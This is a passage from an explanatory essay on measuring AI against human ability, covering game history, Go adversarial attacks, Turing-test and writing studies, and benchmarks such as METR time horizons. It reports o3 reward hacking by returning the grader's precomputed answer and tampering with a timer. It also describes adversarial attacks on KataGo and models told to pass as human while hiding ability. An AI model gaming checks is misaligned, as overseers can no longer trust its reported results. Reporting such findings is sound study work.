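| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38, at least 33 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| ImageNet | untrained human | trained human | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The 1957 date for chess rests on a diagram whose sources AI Impacts could not find. In draughts, according to Time's *machines beating mankind*, the program Chinook became champion in 1994 because its opponent, Marion Tinsley, withdrew due to illness. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that set out to measure how long machines took to cross the human range on more tasks, found that researchers had tested programs on some tasks only against experts, so there is no record of when those programs matched beginners. But even if the dates are wrong by several years, machines took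 decades to cross the human range in the three board games.

This seems to contradict the idea behind Bostrom's image of AI as a train that doesn't stop at "humanville station". Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds, because all humans have much the same brain. If so, a steadily improving AI would pass from the bottom of the human range to the top almost at once.

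Chess programs improved at nearly the same pace before and after they passed the world champion. By AI Impacts' figures, the best program gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. About three quarters of the progress from 1957 to 2020 was within the human range, so the range is wide on the rating scale.

Yudkowsky's claim could still be true, because it is about differences between brains, and chess skill also depends on training. A chess beginner is usually not a village idiot. He may have an excellent brain and never have practiced, so the gap between him and Kasparov is partly a gap in training. The 49 years also include the time people took to invent better methods and faster computers. AlphaZero started from random moves in 2017 and became superhuman within a day. The right kind of learner may therefore cross the human range very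 fast, even if people took half a century to find out how to build it.

How the transition will look to people living through it, though, depends more on how many years it takes than on the scale of possible minds. The top of the human range also matters more than the whole range, because nobody argues about whether a machine is better than the champion while it still loses to weak players. At roughly 45 points a year, a program would take ten years to go from 225 points below the champion to 225 above, and its expected score against the champion would rise from 0.21 to 0.79. This fits Kasparov's memory of a ten-year contest fairly well. Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* quotes his longer view of thousands of years of human dominance, a few decades of weak competition, a few years of real struggle, and then "game over".

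### Sudden jumps

A machine might also cross the human range quickly because progress jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for jumps in the history of technology. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the purpose was to help people think about whether AI progress might be abrupt. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology had reached 600 units and was gaining two a year, then reached 800 five years later. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the advance came 95 years early.

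A study of 38 technological trends found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, represented roughly 2,000 years of progress in the speed of sending a message. Nuclear weapons represented roughly 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump. This share is probably higher than it would be among ordinary technologies, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

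Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress at once. Image recognition didn't jump that far either when AlexNet, the neural network that began the current boom in AI, won the ImageNet contest in 2012, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. Machines still crossed the human range on ImageNet in only three years. Machines can therefore overtake people quickly without a jump in progress, so long as progress is fast compared with the width of the human range.

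### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

An Elo rating treats strength as a single number, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C easily. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program only to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, using less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs.

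Go programs normally learn by playing against copies of themselves. This attacker instead trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It first learned to win on what was almost a technicality. KataGo would pass when it evaluated the position as won, and the attacker would pass too, ending the game with the attacker ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and his colleagues blocked that trick and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. KataGo surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own stones, then lets the attacker surround and capture the whole ring. Longer calculation helped KataGo only a little. The attacker still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

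Human experts learned the method and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently. People have not caught up again at Go. Someone who had not studied the method would lose to KataGo every time, and Wang's team had to experiment on a copy of the program to find it. But KataGo does not dominate humans in the sense of the previous section, even within Go, because amateurs can beat at least one opponent that KataGo loses to.

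KataGo's developer and, later, a team of researchers tried to repair the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of doing so by training new attackers against each repaired program.

| Repair | Result against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Add example positions of the ring trick to KataGo's training | Attackers won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with a new trick, and 56% against the May 2024 version with a variant of the old one |
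| Train program and attacker against each other for nine rounds | An attacker trained with under 5% of the program's computing won 81% of games when the program searched little, but only 4% when it searched more |
| Replace the type of neural network | The attacker won 78% of games |

In the first result, KataGo strangely gives away two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. The second repair worked best, although a different attacker with more computing power still won 42 per cent of games when the repaired program searched much more deeply. Training against attacks taught the programs to resist those attacks, but not to handle rings in general, which amateurs learn to do easily. The program with a different type of network had no such training, and a version of the ring attack worked against it too. Tseng and colleagues suspect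 that self-play is the cause, since a program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may never encounter the situations that would expose its mistake. They think training on a much larger and more varied set of attacks might solve the problem.

### From games to open-ended work

Tseng and colleagues argue that if superhuman Go programs can have such weaknesses, more open-ended systems will probably be even harder to make reliable. That is plausible but far from certain. A model trained on a vast range of human writing has seen far more variety than a program that has only played itself, so it may not have the same kind of blind spot. But there are also many more ways to trick it, since a Go opponent can only place a stone or pass. The Go results at least show that a system with a very high average score can still make mistakes that no competent person would make, and an office using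 such a system might not notice the weakness until someone discovered how to trigger it.

Games also let machines practice in a way that most work doesn't. AlphaZero could learn from game after game because the rules determined who had won as soon as each game ended. Other checkable tasks give similar feedback, so they are the most likely to follow the pattern of Go, in which machines stayed below the best humans for a long time and then quickly passed them. In much other work, such as teaching or writing a novel, people don't agree on how to judge the results, so a large gap in ability might exist without anyone being able to show it as clearly as a 100–0 result does.

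Each of these cases also involved only one task. Deep Blue's victory was almost no help in predicting when a machine would be able to run a shop, and the psychologist Gary Marcus has compared the Riemann proof with Deep Blue. Real jobs combine many tasks, and a system that is superhuman at most of them may still need a person for the rest.

The history of centaur chess may also be weaker evidence about such jobs than it seems. The rules of chess set the goal, checkmate, so the human partner could contribute only better moves or better judgment about whose moves to trust, and programs eventually did both better. In most work, somebody also has to decide what is worth doing and whether the result is what the customer wanted. Programs may learn to do that too, but chess provides no evidence about how long it would take.

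## Blind comparisons of AI work with human work

Conversations and short stories have no winner or rating, so researchers have to ask judges how AI compares with people at them. They usually run a blind comparison, in which the judges don't know whether a person or an AI produced the work. Otherwise, many people would mark down anything labeled as AI work.

### Two questions to ask a judge

Some researchers show judges a piece of human work and a piece of AI work and ask which one the human made. Others ask which one is better. Both kinds of experiment produce a percentage, and the two percentages are easy to confuse.

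| How often judges pick the AI's work | "Which is human?" | "Which is better?" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | They nearly always recognize the AI | They strongly prefer the human's work |
| 50% | They can't tell, or some are reliably right and others reliably wrong | They are evenly divided |
| 90% | They notice a difference but misinterpret it | They strongly prefer the AI's work |

When judges have to say which of two works is human, an AI that aims to be indistinguishable does best if they choose its work 50 per cent of the time. If they chose it 90 per cent of the time, anyone who knew this could reverse their answers and be right nine times in ten. When judges have to say which work is better, they may choose the AI's work 50 per cent of the time and still be able to tell the two apart every time, just as diners who are evenly split between fish and steak can still tell which is which. If AI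 keeps improving, there is no reason for the share of judges who prefer its work to stop at 50 per cent.

### Conversation

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known modern version of Turing's game. Each interrogator used a split screen to text with a person and a machine at the same time, while both tried to come across as human. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online workers, who completed 1,023 usable games.

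OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best. Interrogators took it for the human in 73 per cent of its games, so they were right only 27 per cent of the time, far below Turing's ceiling of 70 per cent. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56 per cent. The researchers told both models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When they left out this persona, the models had only an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human and some background about the game and recent news. GPT-4.5 then fell to 36 per cent and LLaMa to 38 per cent.

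An AI that imitated a typical person perfectly should be judged human 50 per cent of the time, but GPT-4.5 was judged human 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen think interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how people and AI talk. GPT-4.5 had instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old, and a slangy, slightly awkward teenager fits the popular idea of a human better than many real people do. Jones and Bergen suggest that the real players might have done as well with the same instructions.

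The interrogators mostly didn't test for intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Interrogators who judged a player human for not knowing something "any AI should know" were among the most accurate.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite. People from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand chatted from separate rooms for as long as they liked. Interrogators correctly identified the machine, an older OpenAI model called GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games.

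They also played Turing's original version, with a man posing as a woman. Interrogators were right in only 16 of those 37 games (43 per cent), so GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of Turing's standard.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers' models passed, but their own data give this little support. Game length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right, and the interrogator was right in all four games that lasted five minutes or less. Jones and Bergen also repeated their experiment with 15-minute games, slightly longer than the average game against the machine in Temtsin's New Zealand study. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona, and interrogators took it for the human 59 per cent of the time.

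The model and its instructions look like a better explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally, in at most two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. In the San Diego study, GPT-4o, a later model from the same family, fooled interrogators in only 21 per cent of games when it had no persona. The New Zealand interrogators may also have been helped by knowing the university that the machine claimed to attend. The San Diego undergraduates, playing against fellow students, were harder to fool than the online workers.

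An experiment in Finland makes it even less likely that having more time is what lets judges identify a machine. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, and set no time limit. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Each judge put at least three questions to a person and to the model, compared the answers, and gave a final verdict. Before the experiment, Segersven and Henttonen predicted that the model would fail, because its training data probably contained relatively little Finnish and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

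Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count. Excluding those 3, 52 per cent were correct, but with only 33 verdicts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 68 per cent. The Finnish judges may therefore have had some ability to spot the model, though their accuracy was far below the 97 per cent achieved by the judges in New Zealand.

| Experiment | Machine | Length of game | Judges correct |
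|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 64% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | no limit, 14 minutes on average | 97% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | no limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 47%, with 8% undecided |

In the Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the approximate length of the human's answer each time, so that judges couldn't go by length. A real impostor would not have this information, and nobody knows how much difference it made. But the model drafted its own persona. The researchers described the experiment to it, asked it to write instructions for an imitator, and added only the rule about length.

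The Finnish judges relied heavily on colloquial language as a sign of a human, and it usually misled them. They cited it 23 times and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In earlier research with human impostors, language had been the most reliable clue. One judge asked what advice each player would give to their 10-year-old self. One player wrote, roughly, that things aren't always gonna work out and that's ok. The other suggested taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the first player for the human because the answer was colloquial and missing a comma, but it came from the model. Judges who looked for known weaknesses of language models did better.

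The outcome therefore depends partly on how up to date the judges are. If Finns learn that chatbots can write slang, the same model may do worse next year. Each new model may also do better by overcoming a weakness that people have just learned to look for.

It should be harder for an AI to pass for somebody's friend than for a stranger. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. Friends and colleagues then tried to tell the two apart. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, because otherwise interrogators could ask what birthday present they had last given the author.

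Interrogators picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also imitating the author, and the interrogators picked the system seven times. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that neither result differs significantly from chance, but this is weak evidence because the experiment was so small. In the 20 rounds against the real author, the interrogators would have had to be right at least 15 times for the usual statistical test to rule out guessing. They might have been right 13 times by guessing, but also if they could recognize their friend two times in three.

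### Traces that readers miss

Judges might fail to tell AI text from human text because there is no difference to find, or because they overlook differences that exist. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) aimed to distinguish between these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*.

Researchers asked people and GPT models the same questions about very short stories involving deception, irony, persuasion or misunderstanding. Judges saw a human answer and an AI answer to the same story and had to pick out either the human's or the AI's. More than 3,800 people took part. The researchers scored how well judges told the answers apart, with zero meaning they did no better than guessing and higher scores meaning they did better.

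| Judges | GPT-4's answers against humans' | GPT-5's answers against humans' |
|---|---|---|
| People asked to find the AI | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People asked to find the human | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same GPT model, asked to find the AI | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same GPT model, asked to find the human | −1.11 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5 harder to detect than GPT-4, although they still did better than chance. GPT-5 itself had much less trouble than people did. GPT-4's negative score means it could tell the answers apart but got them the wrong way round, because it labelled the longer answers as human when GPT-4 had written them.

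Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to tell AI answers from human ones using features such as length, typos, punctuation and vocabulary. It was right 98 per cent of the time with GPT-4's answers and 93 per cent with GPT-5's. The differences people missed were mostly punctuation and a lack of typos. GPT-5's answers were somewhat closer to human ones than GPT-4's, but still far from identical. Human judges can easily score near 50 per cent even when the answers differ this much.

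Differences in what happens in AI and human stories would be more interesting than differences in punctuation, which is easy to change. *StoryScope* (2026) looked for them in about 61,600 stories that human authors and five language models wrote from the same set of prompts. Classifiers that used narrative choices rather than wording still separated AI stories from human ones after the researchers had edited the style, with a score of 93.9 out of 100. The five models also made similar choices, while human stories were more unusual.

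Someone who reads one AI story can't notice this sameness. A plot that seems fresh at first can seem stale by the tenth time, but an experiment that shows each reader one pair of stories measures only first impressions. A publisher reading hundreds of submissions might judge the same stories differently.

In an August 2026 Villanova University study, ordinary readers could tell little about authorship from a single pair of stories. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) names the researchers as Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 905 people in two experiments each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to identify the human author. They were right about 40 per cent of the time in one experiment and 52 per cent in the other. People with experience of AI did better than others,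 but people familiar with fiction did not.

### Which prose readers prefer

Il Foglio reports that readers in the Villanova study also liked the AI stories more, especially when they wrongly believed that a person had written them. Porter and Machery reported the same preference for AI poetry in 2024, in a paper cited in *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026).

A harder test is whether trained readers prefer AI writing to the work of trained writers. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers with master's degrees from leading American creative writing programs. The writers and three AI models had the same assignment, to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged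 pairs of excerpts, one by a human and one by an AI. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

At first the models had only instructions and examples of the author's work. The trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts, for quality and for how well they captured the author's style. General readers saw no difference in style and preferred the AI's writing for quality, choosing it in 50 to 62 per cent of trials depending on the model.

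The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time, and this changed the experts' verdict.

| How often readers chose the fine-tuned AI | For style | For quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 80% | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment with fewer general readers. Experts preferred the human writing 82.7 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, and the AI writing 62 per cent of the time afterwards. The exact figures therefore depend somewhat on the analysis, but both papers report the reversal. In interviews, some of the writers said that learning they had preferred the AI's work shook their confidence in their own taste.

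The AI won narrowly on quality, with 58 per cent of the experts' preferences, and the task suited it. ChatGPT had been fine-tuned on everything an author had published, and then had to write a page in that author's style. The human writers had to imitate the author too, which is probably not what most of them had trained for or did best. A page is also too short to show whether a writer can build a plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the models of the time couldn't maintain their quality over thousands of words, though they expect later models to do so. The models they tested date from 2024.

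The general readers also barely agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 before the AI was fine-tuned and 0.12 afterwards. The trained writers scored 0.41 and 0.67. The general readers chose the fine-tuned AI 70 per cent of the time, but they differed widely in which excerpts they preferred. The trained writers had much more similar standards, and AI met them only after fine-tuning.

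The experts seem to have disliked the earlier AI excerpts because of mannerisms common in AI prose, such as clichés. Before fine-tuning, the more confidently a commercial AI detector flagged an excerpt, the less the trained writers liked it. The detector caught 97 per cent of these excerpts but only 3 per cent of those written after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's worth of raw text cost $81 for the typical author, about 0.3 per cent of what the writers would have charged. That excludes the human work of turning the raw text into a publishable book. AI that can outwrite an expert for a page may therefore be cheap long before AI can write a good novel by itself.

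### Office work

GDPval, a test OpenAI released in September 2025, compares AI work with human work in 44 occupations. OpenAI chose them from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, selecting occupations that pay a lot in total wages and consist mostly of work on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one was better or both were equally good.

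The headline figure is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. The best model in the original test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6 per cent. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for its own GPT-5.2. Much newer models have since replaced both.

Counting ties this way favors the AI. If it wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 15 and loses 45, it scores 55 per cent even though it loses more often than it wins. By the same method, the human would score 60 per cent. A score of 50 per cent therefore means the two are equal only if there are no ties. GPT-5.2's score is high enough that it won more often than it lost unless more than about 42 per cent of the comparisons were ties.

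A more serious criticism is that GDPval's tasks leave out a lot of what professionals do, as OpenAI acknowledges. The AI gets complete instructions and all the files it needs, and hands in its work once. A real client often doesn't know exactly what they want, changes their mind after seeing a draft, or forgets to mention an important document. Someone has to notice these problems, and in GDPval the person who wrote the task has already done that part of the job. A high score is therefore good evidence that AI can produce a fully specified document as well as an expert, but much weaker evidence that it could do the expert's job or even finish a complete freelance project.

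### What passing as human proves

Passing for a person doesn't show the limit of what an AI can do because, as Turing saw, the AI has to hide whatever it does better than a person. In the instructions that ChatGPT 5.2 drafted for the Finnish experiment, the aim is "not to appear intelligent or helpful". The AI may forget details and answer evasively, and it should avoid understanding everything too quickly.

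Passing doesn't show that a machine is better than people either, or even better than other machines. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators took GPT-4o without a persona for a human 21 per cent of the time and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, 23 per cent of the time, though few people would call the two equally intelligent. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. In the 15-minute games, GPT-5 scored 59 per cent and the much older LLaMa-3.1 scored 56. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game may test how humanlike a system seems more than how intelligent it is.

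Asking which work is better avoids this problem, because underperforming would not help the AI, but the answer depends on who is judging. Before fine-tuning, general readers preferred the quality of AI prose, while trained writers preferred human prose by a wide margin, though both groups read the same kind of excerpts.

That experiment also complicates the prediction that AI work will become indistinguishable from human work before it becomes better. Before fine-tuning, general readers already preferred the quality of the AI's prose, although a detector could recognize 97 per cent of it. The fine-tuning that made the prose hard to detect also made trained writers prefer it. At least in short pieces of writing, people may start to prefer AI work while a machine or an attentive reader can still easily identify it.

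## Test scores and task lengths

Blind comparisons measure AI against people at one point in time. To measure how fast AI is improving, researchers give the same test to successive models, but models keep saturating the tests. A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. After that, a much better model may score only a point or two higher, or no higher at all.

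### How quickly the hard tests filled up

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, keeps most of the problems in its FrontierMath test secret. The hardest ones, called Tier 4, are at the level of mathematical research. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which grew out of François Chollet's ideas about learning, need almost no specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player also has to work out the goal.

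| Test | Best score around release | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | a few per cent, March 2025 | 54%, December 2025; 77%, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 30%, July 2026; 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved all the September scores. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the model then solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

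Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tested Astra with two harnesses on the same day. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves, and manages its record of what has happened. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9 per cent with the other, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing a long record.

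The lower figure is the fair figure for comparing Astra with other models. There is a case for using the higher one to compare AI with people, since human players also remember what they learned earlier. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, but ARC Prize did not conclude that it was AGI.

The scoring also makes progress on ARC-AGI-3 look more sudden than it was. ARC Prize divides the number of moves a person needs by the number a system needs, and squares the result. A system that needs ten times as many moves as a person to finish a level scores 1 per cent on it, and one that needs twice as many scores 25 per cent. Halving the number of moves therefore quadruples the score until the system is as efficient as the person. Models were very poor at these games in March, but a score of 0.5 per cent doesn't mean that people were 200 times better.

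In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath, after addressing errors in the questions or answers of 42 per cent of its problems. The new version has 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50, so the July 2025 and September 2026 scores come from slightly different tests. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, and the best model of 2025 deserved credit for all of them, it would still have scored less than 50 per cent, so the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

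Contamination is harder to rule out. If a model has seen the questions during training, it may remember the answers. OpenAI found in February 2026 that this had happened with SWE-bench Verified, a popular test made from real programming problems on public websites. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had checks that rejected correct solutions. Leaked questions raise a model's score and faulty checks lower it, but the two errors may not cancel out.

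Keeping test questions secret gives some protection. But OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, so a top score by an OpenAI model calls for extra care. A company can also train its models on new puzzles of the same type as those in a secret test. The models would then learn a real skill, but the test would no longer measure how well they handle unfamiliar problems.

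### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

A test with tasks of many different lengths should take longer to saturate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, set out such a test in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR pays skilled people to do a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful ones take. Some tasks take a person a few seconds and others take many hours. METR then has a model try each task several times and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

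probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and β measures how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is exactly one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. For a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.7, the curve gives these results:

| Time the task takes a person | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
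|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

This model's 50 per cent time horizon is 4 hours, and its 80 per cent horizon is 1 hour. If the curve kept its shape, the model would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes or less. An employer who can easily check the work and try again may care about the 50 per cent horizon, but one who can't check it may care more about the 99 per cent horizon.

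A time horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can keep working. A model might finish a 4-hour task in ten minutes, or run all night and fail.

METR's published horizons have grown enormously:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
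| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the values for 2025 are probably a little high.

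The horizon's doubling time depends on where the trend line begins. In METR's January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Other estimates from 2026 fall within that range. Britain's AI Security Institute got 4.2 months for the 80 per cent horizon, and Anthropic said roughly four months.

These differences grow quickly in forecasts. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every T days reaches 12 × 2^(d/T) hours after d days. The table starts from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and counts 40 hours as a working week.

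| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 206 hours, about 5 working weeks | about 3,500 hours, or 88 working weeks |
| 196 days | 44 hours, about 1 working week | about 160 hours, or 4 working weeks |

The two forecasts, both based on METR's data, differ by a factor of nearly five after one year and 22 after two. In early 2028, AI would be able to manage projects that take a person well over a year if the faster trend holds, or a month's work if the slower one does.

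METR will find it hard to tell which of them is right, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for the model. It has few tasks that take people more than a day or two, partly because paying experts to do them is expensive. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks as well, the estimate depends on a handful of results. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, before the March correction, was about 14.5 hours, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. In June 2026 METR also published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and said they were not robust.

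Even the reliable figures can overstate AI's ability relative to an experienced employee's. The people METR times are skilled but usually new to the code they work on. Kwa, West and colleagues found that such people took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. A task that counts as 12 hours' work might therefore take somebody who knows the system an hour or two.

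METR's tasks are also mostly ones that a program can check, because there are thousands of attempts to score. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 programming tasks from real projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but when METR's researchers inspected code that had passed, none of it was good enough for the projects to accept unchanged. The usual faults were missing documentation, too few tests and poor style. The model is old now, and later ones may avoid many of these faults, but the result shows that an automatic score can miss part of a job. METR's horizons are weak evidence about work that no program can score, such as calming an angry customer.

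Some models also cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes asking OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer. Cheating that METR misses makes the measured horizon too long. METR counts the cheating it catches as failure, which may make the horizon too short, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly.

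### One scale for many tests

Epoch deals with saturation by combining many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose one group of models has taken an easy old test and a harder one, and a later group has taken the harder test and a very hard new one. The shared test links the two groups, much as a chess player with a long career links champions who never met. Epoch uses a curve of the same shape as METR's:

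expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the scores it has. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the top score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Progress sped up at about the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The pace has not clearly changed since then, with the top score rising by about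 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

A 15-point rise in the index may not always represent the same gain in intelligence, but the index at least improves on raw scores by correcting for the way gains shrink as scores approach 100 per cent. On a test where each 10-point rise in the index triples the odds of a correct answer, a model that starts at 10 per cent would go to 25, then 50, 75 and 90. The index rises by 10 each time, but the score rises by 15, 25, 25 and 15.

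But equal odds are a statistical convenience, and nobody has shown that they correspond to equal amounts of intelligence. Epoch could have published 2^(C/10) instead of C. The models would rank in the same order, but a steady gain of 15 points a year would become a capability that nearly triples every year. The index is therefore good evidence that Astra is more capable than GPT-5 and that models began to pass new tests faster in 2024, but it doesn't show whether intelligence is growing linearly or exponentially. It also compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show when they surpass people.

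### Predicting text

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed tracking a measure that doesn't depend on tasks. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), he recalled a night in 2023 when early results with reasoning models convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". He followed it on November 22 with OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which describes how the company measures progress toward such machines.

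A language model starts out by learning to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers call this stage pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts tokens in text that it didn't see in training. For each token, they look up the probability p that the model gave to the one that actually came next, and then average over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

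Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

Pachocki's figures are log-perplexities, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives them as perplexity scores, but perplexity can't be lower than 1. The figures were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own computer code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

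| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | "Transformative" skill in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One recent model | about 0.76 | "Groundbreaking" results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | More such abilities, of an unknown kind |

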